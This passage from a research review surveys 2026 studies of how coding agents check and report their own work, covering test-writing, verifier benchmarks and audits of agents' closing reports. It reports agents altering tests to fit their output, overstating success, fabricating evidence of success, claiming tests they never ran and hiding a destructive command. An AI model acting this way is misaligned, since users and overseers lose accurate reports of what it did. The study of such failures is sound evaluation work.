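| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |

All six models succeeded more often in SimpleAgent than in single-pass trials, but two of them, GLM-5.2 and Luna, did not become more consistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most. On one vibration task, it went from no successes to five out of five.

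Six models and 17 tasks make 102 combinations per harness. With SimpleAgent, the number of successes rose in 41 combinations, including ten that previously had none, and fell in 12. With OpenHands, it rose in 31 and fell in 18. Many of these changes could be due to chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 60% would get different counts in two sets of five trials about three times in four. The averages over all 17 tasks are more reliable.

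Some losses occurred because the model ran out of budget, mainly in OpenHands. Kimi K3 solved one of the tasks on separating surfaces in all five single-pass trials, but in all five OpenHands runs it used up its tokens without submitting anything. Other losses had a different cause, as when Luna went from five successes to none on a vibration task in OpenHands, although it submitted code every time.

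### Writing code and writing tests

Hamdi and colleagues also had all 15 models write tests, again in a single response. The prompt described what each test should check. A test counted as a success only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program the evaluators had prepared for it.

| | Successful tests | Correct code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
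| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

The two columns measure different things, so comparing Fable's ranks is more informative than comparing its scores of 87.1% for code and 49.9% for tests. Fable ranked first at writing correct code but eighth at writing tests, while Luna ranked eleventh at code and third at tests. With the shape functions supplied, Fable solved the two plate-bending tasks in all ten trials, but none of the tests it wrote for them succeeded. An agent's ability to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether its tests would catch a mistake.

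These models could not run their tests, and they had not written the faulty programs. Hamdi and colleagues examined the trajectories to see how agents check their own work.

### Six ways the self-checks failed

They analysed all 249 agent runs whose submitted code failed the independent evaluation. In every run, the agent had done some kind of check. Most submissions had more than one weakness, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

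| Weakness in the self-check | SimpleAgent | OpenHands | Total | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | 105 | 77 | 182 | 73.1% |
| Generic checks | 103 | 72 | 175 | 70.3% |
| Error shared by code and test | 40 | 31 | 71 | 28.5% |
| Test altered to fit the output | 17 | 13 | 30 | 12.0% |
| Untested late edit | 14 | 1 | 15 | 6.0% |
| Tolerance too loose | 9 | 2 | 11 | 4.4% |

Poor coverage means that the agent never tried the conditions under which its code fails. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. Its tests passed, but the program failed when the evaluators used distorted elements. The program uses a matrix called the Jacobian to convert between an element's real shape and a standard cube. For an aligned cube, all the entries off the matrix's diagonal are zero, so the test would miss mistakes such as swapping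 the matrix's rows and columns.

GLM-5.2 relied on generic checks in the same task. It confirmed that its stiffness matrix (the table of numbers that relates forces to displacements) was symmetric, that moving the whole body without deforming it gave the expected response, and that the Jacobian gave the right volume for a unit cube. Plenty of wrong code also has these properties. For example, doubling every entry in a correct stiffness matrix leaves it symmetric, and a rigid movement still produces no force, but the displacements under a steady load are half what they should be. GLM-5.2's program also failed on distorted elements.

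Of the 249 submissions, 220 had at least one of these two weaknesses and 137 had both. On the barcode problem, for example, trying a checker only at lengths 3 and 4 would be poor coverage, and confirming only that a set has no repeated words would be a generic check.

When the code and the test share an error, even a specific test on the right case can pass. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in a task about metal that gets stronger as it deforms. It used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests, which passed. The program failed four of the evaluators' five checks. The barcode agent would make this mistake if its search program and its verifier both counted differing positions.

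In a related task, Kimi K3 started with a test whose expected stress was correct, and the program's output didn't match it. The agent replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the program's output instead of correcting the program. The revised test passed, but the program failed three of five checks. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash account for 19 of the 30 altered tests.

When an agent edits its code after its last test, the test results don't cover the version it submits. After its tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated the plastic strain, the part of a deformation that remains when the load is removed. It submitted the new version without rerunning the tests. The program reported a negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible because that total can only grow. Nearly all the late edits happened in SimpleAgent, whose submission gate doesn't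 compare the submitted code with the code that ran.

The rarest weakness was a tolerance that allowed too much error. Numerical tests need some tolerance because computers round their results. In one of Luna's tests, the permitted error was larger than the displacement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The submission failed all six of the evaluators' checks.

### What the percentages measure

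Hamdi and colleagues defined the six categories after reading more than 20 failed trajectories and testing draft definitions on model judges. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then independently labelled each of the 249 cases, using the task, the trajectory, the submitted code, the reference program and the evaluation results. In 104 cases, all three chose exactly the same labels. GPT-6 Astra assigned the final labels for the other 145 after reading the evidence and the judges' reasons. It could add or remove labels and did not have to follow the majority.

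On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement ranged from 0.55 for loose tolerances to 0.88 for late edits. It was 0.61 for poor coverage and 0.67 for generic checks, so the two most common labels are also among the more subjective. The judges also knew that every submission had failed and could see where, which makes it easy to name a test that the agent should have run.

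The six models completed 1,020 runs in the two harnesses, of which 677 succeeded, 249 submitted wrong code and 94 submitted nothing. The shares are percentages of the 249 wrong submissions. Poor coverage appears in 73.1% of these, but nobody looked for it in the 677 successes, where it may be just as common, since an agent with weak tests still succeeds if its code happens to be right. The study therefore can't show how much a generic check raises the risk of failure.

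A user might care more about how often submitted code is wrong. Across both harnesses, 249 of 926 submissions (27%) were wrong. The rate was 12% for Claude Opus 5 (19 of 164) and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna (68 of 165).

### How code and tests come to share an error

Passing tests are good evidence that a program is correct only if the program and the tests are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this problem as a common-mode failure, an engineering term for parts that fail together from a common cause. Here the cause is a misreading of the specification that shapes both the program and the tests. Handing the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading, for instance from the first agent's code or explanations. Two copies of the same model may also misread a specification in the same way without any contact.

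*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how faulty code affects the tests that models write after it. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of short programming tasks. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave wrong answers, discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining one for each task. The models then wrote tests for these programs. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

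This is stronger evidence than the labels in the finite element study because the researchers controlled whether the faulty code came first. It suggests that writing tests from the specification alone is well worth doing. But those tests still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers picked faults hard to find. The models were also small, and a stronger model might do better under both conditions.

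### A tester that cannot read the source code

Hamdi and colleagues tried a remedy like this. They split SimpleAgent into a coder and a tester, which have separate conversations but both receive the specification. The coder may run its program at most three times before it has to hand over a version for testing. The tester writes tests from the specification and runs them on a compiled version of the program, whose Python source it cannot read. It sends back written comments and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. It keeps its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester can submit.

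This design addresses several of the six weaknesses. The coder can't alter a test to fit its output or make a late edit unnoticed. Because the tester never sees the source code, it can't copy a mistake from it, but it may still delete or rewrite its own tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a stricter version for software repair, in which one agent writes a test that fails on the original code and the test stays fixed while another agent works on the repair.

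When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, Pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed it was 84.7%.

In one task, on rubber-like material, Fable, as the coder, checked its first version against an exact solution for a uniform stretch, and the two agreed to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and other ways of dividing the material into elements, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Its comments led Fable to correct the tangent, the derivative that the solver uses to choose its next step, but four tests still failed. Astra then added a test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had accumulated by then, as well as the independent evaluation.

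Fable's check was specific and extremely precise, but it covered only one kind of deformation. Astra's last test was a generic check, the kind that agents relied on too heavily in the 249 failures. Generic checks are useful for exposing errors, but they become a problem when an agent treats passing them as proof that its code is correct.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the separate tester. Neither Fable nor Astra ran alone in SimpleAgent, so the pair can be compared only with their single-pass scores of 79.4% and 68.8%. The pair could also run code, exchange comments and use up to two million tokens. Claude Opus 5 gained 11 points on Pass^3 just from moving to SimpleAgent. If Fable had gained as much, it would have reached about 91% without a tester. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends comparing separate roles with a single agent on a matched budget,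 and Hamdi and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

The tester also approved wrong code in 16 of the 170 runs. Fifteen of those were on the two tasks where the coder has to write the Specht triangle's shape functions itself. When the prompt supplied these functions, both pairs solved plate bending every time. A tester that can't derive a formula is unlikely to notice an error in it, however well the harness separates the tester from the coder.

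A simpler outside signal also helps. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code left by the one before. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents didn't see the results. On average the agents completed 51% of chains. When they were told that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%. With only that message, agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When they were also given the name of the failing test, they repaired between a quarter and a half, but the share of chains in which an earlier test broke rose by three to nine percentage points.

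The agents could not have produced this signal by rereading the code. When models were asked whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

### Testing a stand-in for the real program

A sound test can also miss the code that matters. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, ran 12 models on 61 software tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements in stages and reports failures. Of the 732 runs with such reports, 263 ended in failure. In 198 of those (75.3%), the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or checked something else instead.

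In one case, the agent tested an internal routine for merging data. The test passed, but the live service still used the old code and the user's problem remained. Other agents tested a custom example instead of the program's default output, or a component they had connected by hand for the test.

The 75.3% includes both skipped checks and misdirected ones, so it doesn't show how often an agent's test passed but checked the wrong thing. As in the finite element study, the reviewers examined only failures, and successful agents may have taken the same shortcuts. The reviewers also used this only as a secondary label. They gave each failure a separate primary cause, most often incorrect behaviour (70 cases) or code that no longer built or ran (69).

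The user's reports helped less than the tester's comments did in the rubber task. Agents fully repaired only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%) within the two revisions they were allowed. Each report described at most two problems, and a repair counted only if the code also met every earlier requirement.

The equivalent mistake in a search would be to verify a list of codewords in memory and then submit a file from a different step. Yeung guards against this by requiring the agent to re-verify every saved result in a fresh process.

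### How well agents write verifiers

The verifier for a search problem must reject every invalid candidate and accept every valid one, including candidates that look nothing like what the agent expected. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could write checks that do both. An agent received one written requirement from a real software project and a program meant to satisfy it, then wrote checks and test inputs. The evaluators ran the checks on a correct program, a faulty one, and alternatives that differed only in ways the requirement permits.

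The first three columns of results cover all 291 tasks. The last two cover a subset of 100 tasks, for which the evaluators sometimes showed the agents a correct program and sometimes a faulty one.

| | Caught the faulty program | Rejected a valid program | All verdicts right | All right, shown correct code | All right, shown faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65% | 46% |
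| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68% | 39% |

The instructions told the agents to follow the written requirement rather than the program, and didn't reveal whether the program was correct. Seeing a faulty program still lowered the share of fully correct verdicts by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 often wrote checks that accepted the fault they had been shown. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught most faults, but their checks rejected the correct program much more often. Konstantinou and colleagues found this effect in small models on short tasks, and these results show it in strong agents working on real projects.

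The faults were hard to detect because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that the project's original tests had missed. When they replaced the agents' test inputs with inputs known to expose the fault, three of the four agents' checks still missed most of the faults they had previously missed. With the new inputs, the checks written by the fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught about two thirds of the faults they had previously missed.

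Agents seem to be better at finding inputs that expose faults than at stating what the output should be. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a coding agent wrote up to 50 test inputs for each of 41 programming-contest problems. Its inputs caught 95.2% of a pool of faulty programs, compared with 80.9% for the strongest existing method. These percentages can be used to compare methods, but they aren't absolute detection rates. Agents did worse on whole applications. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents received detailed specifications of 165 applications, and even the best agents' tests caught fewer than 60% of the planted faults. Most of the tests were valid (88% passed on the correct program), but they often left out the relevant combinations of inputs.

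Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, come closest to the job that a search agent faces. Given a task, a model wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. The 222 tasks involved using tools, changing records in simulated services and repairing software. Yin and colleagues ran each verifier on hidden valid and invalid solutions, 4,993 in total, and scored it as follows:

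Score = (% of valid solutions accepted) + (% of invalid solutions rejected) − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. GPT-6 Astra did best, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because a verifier that rejects everything also rejects every invalid solution. In a separate batch of Astra's verifiers, between 68 and 75 of the 222 rejected everything under each of four settings, and they produced more than 93% of the wrong rejections.

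One of these verifiers was for a task in which a bank's assistant handles a credit card request. The verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allows, so it rejected all nine valid solutions, each of which used the lookup. The agent had tried a solution of its own, but that solution didn't include the lookup, and the test failed anyway because the agent had used up its 20 allowed executions. The agent submitted the verifier while acknowledging that it had never seen a valid solution pass.

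Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers in detail. In eight cases, no valid solution had passed during the agent's own testing. In the other eight, the agent had tested only solutions that fitted its mistaken assumption. In one software repair, for example, the verifier rejected fixes made in certain files, but the agent's test solution happened to change a different file. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 to explain known failures, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

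An agent working on the barcode problem would soon notice a verifier that rejects everything, because not even 000, 111, 222, 333 would pass. Wrongly accepted solutions are harder to spot and more harmful in a search for the largest set. Across the 19 models, verifiers failed to reject between 4% and 21% of invalid solutions. Testing on a known valid set can't expose this fault, so the agent also needs invalid examples that are nearly valid, such as the pair 0123 and 1230, from a source other than its own distance function.

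## Studies of how agents read and report results

A correct verifier helps only if the agent runs it, reads its output properly and claims no more than the output shows. Suppose an agent working on the barcode problem has a set of 120 words. A correct verifier compares all 7,140 pairs and prints that the smallest distance is 3, so the set is valid. The agent can still go wrong in four ways:

- It gets the facts wrong, for example by reporting that the smallest distance is 2.
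- It gets the facts right but draws the wrong verdict, for example by rejecting the set because it thinks the distance must exceed 3.
- It claims more than the check covered, for example that no valid set has 121 words.
- It reports the check without having run it.

Clearer output might keep an agent from misreading a result, but only the log of executed commands can show that a check never ran. Yeung's agent overclaimed by not saying in its summary that some solver results were unproven.

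### How early failed runs go wrong

Zhao and colleagues compared 1,184 failed runs with 610 successful ones. The runs came from seven models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses on 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the whole trajectory and decided every label. They agreed closely (0.83 for root causes, where 1 is perfect), although seeing the same draft may have made their answers more similar.

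They marked three steps in each failed run: the decisive error, which in hindsight led to the failure; the point of no return, after which the agent never got back on track; and the first step whose output showed that something was wrong. The median positions were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Measured within each run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, so the agent often had less time for a repair than the median positions suggest.

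In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and change into its directory. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this as success, but it had not moved. If the search found nothing, the command would have stayed in the current directory and still ended with exit code 0. The agent built the whole site in the wrong place before Git reported, at step 23, that the directory was not a repository. Printing the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

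| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
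| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error, or could have got it with a simple check. Misreading output accounts for only 4.4%, but that figure is probably too low because some unchecked assumptions began with a misreading.

One agent, for example, had to set up a shared directory. It ran a command that would create the directory and, if that worked, use the program sudo to add a group of users. The output was "sudo: not found", and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory. In fact it had already created the directory, since the shell would not have tried sudo otherwise. The agent then created a second directory elsewhere and confirmed that its permissions were correct. Zhao and colleagues label this a false assumption, but the agent had also misread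 the output.

Errors were common in successful runs too. In 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable. (These must be shares of the runs that received a signal, since 92% is more than 74%.)

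Part of this gap comes from how the study defines its terms. A successful run had its whole length to respond, while a failed run had only until its point of no return, and the first visible sign often appeared after that. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how many failed runs a quicker response would have saved.

An outside monitor did not catch many of these failures in time either. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. It identified 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the core requirements.

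These agents solved 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and harness. Stronger models fail less often, and perhaps for different reasons.

### Right facts and the wrong verdict

In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave small models records of software tests and scored the facts they reported separately from their verdicts. In one condition, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it declined to give a verdict that the facts supported. The 50 responses cover only 25 checks, each run twice.

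A second experiment produced the reverse pattern. Gao asked for 128 responses and received 122 usable verdicts, all correct. But 16 of those 122 responses misreported the facts, and another 11 claimed more than the record supported. Grading only the verdicts would have missed the faulty accounts in these 27 responses (22%).

In a search, wrongly declining to give a verdict is usually the less harmful mistake, because the agent only has to repeat the check. A correct verdict with wrong facts can do more damage later. If an agent correctly accepts a set but records the wrong smallest distance, the next session may build on that error.

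### When "unknown" is the right result

A test can pass or fail only if it runs. Gao records a result as unknown when the program crashes before the test begins.

In one of Gao's examples, a small Qwen model was repairing pytest, a Python testing tool, when it deleted the return value of a neighbouring function. Pytest uses that function at startup, so it crashed before reaching any of the four tests. Gao then restored the return value and left the rest of the agent's edit in place.

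| Version of the program | Test of the requested repair | Three tests of existing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | fail | pass |
| Official repair | pass | pass |
| Agent's version | unknown | unknown |
| Agent's version, return value restored | fail | pass |

An agent that read the crash as four failures might have looked for four faults. Three of the tests had nothing wrong with them, but the crash hid a real fault in the requested repair. When a test result is "unknown", the agent should fix whatever stopped the test from starting and run it again.

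Treating "unknown" as a pass is equally wrong. In a task on Django, a framework for building websites, an agent broke a function that the test program needed in order to start. Both requested test suites came back unknown, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. In three other runs on the same task, the agent broke startup in a similar way but did not claim success.

A search can produce unknown results in the same way. If a solver crashes while loading a graph, the agent learns nothing about how large a valid set can be. Recording "no larger set found" would make a software fault look like evidence about the codes.

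### A test that passed because of a different operation

Another Django task shows how a test can run properly, pass, and still not support the agent's claim. Programs often collect output in memory and send it in batches, and "flushing" the output sends whatever has collected so far. Django's commands write through a wrapper around the real output. Calling flush on the wrapper had no effect, and the task was to make it flush the real output.

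The project's test does four things in order:

1. It writes "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. It calls flush on the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK" through the wrapper.
4. It checks that something has flushed the real output at least once.

The Qwen model made every write flush the real output instead of repairing the wrapper's flush. Steps 1 and 3 therefore flush the output, and the check in step 4 passes even though step 2 still does nothing. Devstral, another small model, made step 2 work as intended.

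Gao wrote a stricter test that erases the record of earlier flushes before calling flush on the wrapper. He also tried the repairs on an output that accepts writes but has no flush operation.

| | Original | Official repair | Qwen's repair | Devstral's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's test | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Flushes caused by step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stricter test | fail | pass | fail | pass |
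| Output with no flush operation | pass | pass | fail | pass |

Qwen's repair also broke something that had worked before, because every write now calls an operation that some outputs don't have.

The project's test is weak even for the official repair. When Gao removed step 2, the call the test was meant to examine, the test still passed, probably because Python automatically flushes the wrapper when discarding it.

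The Qwen model produced this repair in two runs and reported success both times. The test had passed, but that showed only that something had flushed the output. A search agent would make a similar mistake if it took a results file as evidence that its latest run had finished, when an earlier run had written the file. Gao's example covers one task and one faulty repair, and he doesn't estimate how often this happens.

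### Failures that agents explained away

An agent can also see a test fail and decide that the failure doesn't matter. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages. Each agent extended its own earlier code and never saw the hidden test results. Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole.

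Three language models labelled how each stage ended and, where the agent dismissed a failure, what evidence it had. The first author then labelled a sample of 180 stages without seeing the models' labels. He agreed with the majority of the models on how the stage ended in 165 cases, and on the evidence for a dismissal in 41 of 44 cases.

In 367 stages, the agent's last test run failed. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it had done so in only 23 of the 321.

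The agent was probably right to dismiss some of these failures. When its last test failed, the new behaviour still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, not much less than the 52.7% when the last test passed. The agent's tests were a poor guide, partly because many were weak or wrong. But without running the test on the starting code, the agent had little basis for deciding which failures to ignore.

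Even that comparison would not have shown who caused the failure, because every stage after the first begins with code that the same agent wrote. A failure that was "already there" could still be the agent's own. According to Wang and colleagues, errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

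### Submitting an answer and getting it right

Companies that use coding agents rarely have a reliable test for every task, so they may instead check whether the agent finishes. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how misleading this can be. Four models each attempted 50 software repairs five times, and Mehta ran the projects' tests on every submission.

| | Submitted a repair | Repair passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no success |
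|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives GPT-5's figures next to a total of 1,750 runs, but those figures come from GPT-5's 250 ordinary runs. The total also includes runs by the other three models and 750 runs in which Mehta tested extra instructions.

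On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a wrong repair in all five runs. The repairs for a task tended to resemble each other, which Mehta takes as a sign that the model kept misreading the task in the same way. That seems likely, but his evidence is weak because he compares these repairs with repairs for different tasks, which change different code and would differ anyway. Still, an operator who ran GPT-5 five times on one of these tasks and checked whether the repairs agreed could easily have become falsely confident in them.

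On the five tasks where Gemini never submitted anything, its runs repeated the same commands in loops, and on four of the five they typically lasted until about the 250-step limit. Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly because it submitted less often. Submitting nothing is better for the user than submitting a wrong repair, but it doesn't show that the model knew it had failed.

Two simple instructions did little to help. GPT-5 succeeded 44.4% of the time with neither instruction, 46.0% when asked to explain its understanding of the problem before editing, and 44.0% when asked to write a failing test first. In a separate experiment, Mehta repaired the code beforehand and gave the models the old bug report. Each model edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs.

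### What agents claim in their reports

A user who wasn't watching the agent work often has only its closing report to rely on. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They began with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They determined what had gone wrong with 339 claims, some of which belong to more than one category.

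| Category | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% |
| Unsupported or wrong technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

Most of these agents had done real work. One rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", but it had relied on a health check that belonged to an older version.

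Some misreported observations are simple factual errors. One agent added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14, although the directory listing showed ten. In another case, the agent filtered out information it needed. It ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files and ended with "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

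A filter that keeps only the best value and discards the solver's status would be just as dangerous for a search agent. Agents often need to filter output to save space in the context window, but the filter should always keep the status.

We can't infer from these proportions which errors are most common overall, because the sample contains only claims that a user questioned. It's easier to notice that a plugin hangs than that a report gives the wrong cause for a problem.

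To measure how often reports are unfaithful, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of conversations and checked 435 reports against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. The share of claims that were false or unsupported is lower, because one such claim is enough to count a report. Their published detection rates correspond to 484 such claims among the 2,356 they could settle, or about one in five. The conversations come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so company projects may differ.

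Yang and colleagues also built a detector that reads the report and the trajectory without running any code. It uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of checks based on their categories. It caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 42 faithful ones. When asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, Astra caught 289 and wrongly flagged 78. These counts, too, are calculated from the published rates. Telling the model what to look for seems to help considerably. However, the same researchers defined the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so some of its agreement with the labels may come from shared judgements.

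Overclaiming continues in newer models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the behaviours OpenAI found in coding work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Checks that never ran

Agents seem to invent checks they never ran less often than they overstate success. In the taxonomy by Yang and colleagues, most invented checks would fall under misreported actions, which account for only 13 of the 339 claims, and some of those 13 concern other actions. But users may be less likely to challenge an invented check, since they would have to read the command log to discover it.

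*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs. It counts runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did at least one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the other agents never did. The count combines all three behaviours, so we can't tell how many runs involved a false claim about tests.

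An agent can also run a command that only looks like a check. Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution*, examined nine runs in which a Qwen model claimed to have verified its repair but had not properly tested for the problem. In some, the agent had run a program that just printed a success message. In others, it had written a test that could not fail. Both leave a command in the log and an exit code of 0, so a monitor has to look at what the command did. Zhang and colleagues chose the runs because they contained such claims, so the nine cases don't measure how common this is.

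Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of their failed runs, the agent claimed a result or a finished task and backed it with false evidence, which they call fabricated success. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run had become unrecoverable, so it usually hid a failure that had already happened. Monitoring for fabrication could therefore stop a user from accepting bad work, but it would usually come too late to save the run.

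### What one outside message repairs

Agents that miss their own mistakes can be told when they have made one. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed more chains of requests after receiving a bare "verification failed" message. Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much an agent needs to be told.

Agents repaired more mistakes after the message, between a third and a half, in runs that kept a whole chain in one conversation, perhaps because they could still see their earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta also counted individual tests. Without a message, agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 28% to 60% after one message.

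The improvement came from the message itself, since starting again from the same code without it did not help. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been correct all along.

Repeating the message brought diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one message and 54% to 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. One message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message, probably because an agent that has misunderstood a request can keep repairing the wrong thing unless it knows where to look. A verifier for the barcode problem can easily give similar help by printing the two words that are too close together, since it has already calculated their distance.

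Outside checks can also be wrong, so Cuadron and Gupta rejected some correct submissions at random in tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains. About 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the messages, but agents still did no worse than with no outside check.

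This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a second model as the outside check. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code, and the stricter models rejected between 41% and 58% of correct code. At that rate, false alarms would probably cancel most of the gain. The more lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of wrong code, so they would rarely have sent the message when an agent needed it.

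## Audits of the verifiers

Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions on purpose, but real verifiers also reject correct answers by mistake. Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive.

False negatives make an agent look worse than it is. In a search for records, false positives usually do more harm because real records are rare. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a real record, and the verifier accepts every real record but also one in every 1,000 other candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts about eleven, and about ten of those are wrong. The proportion of wrong ones may be even higher in practice, because a search builds on high-scoring candidates and so tends to return to the same flaw in the verifier.

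### Failures that belonged to the verifier

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) used hidden verifiers to score coding agents on restoring scientific software that no longer ran and building engineering and business programs from written specifications. While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers found 28 defects in these verifiers, including 24 false negatives and two false positives. They had initially blamed the model in all but one case.

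Four of the verifiers' tolerances were tighter than the method prescribed by the specification could meet, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would still have failed. The researchers' first test did not reveal this because it ran the reference program through each verifier, and that program had generated the expected answers itself. They found the problem by solving every case again with the prescribed method and measuring the error.

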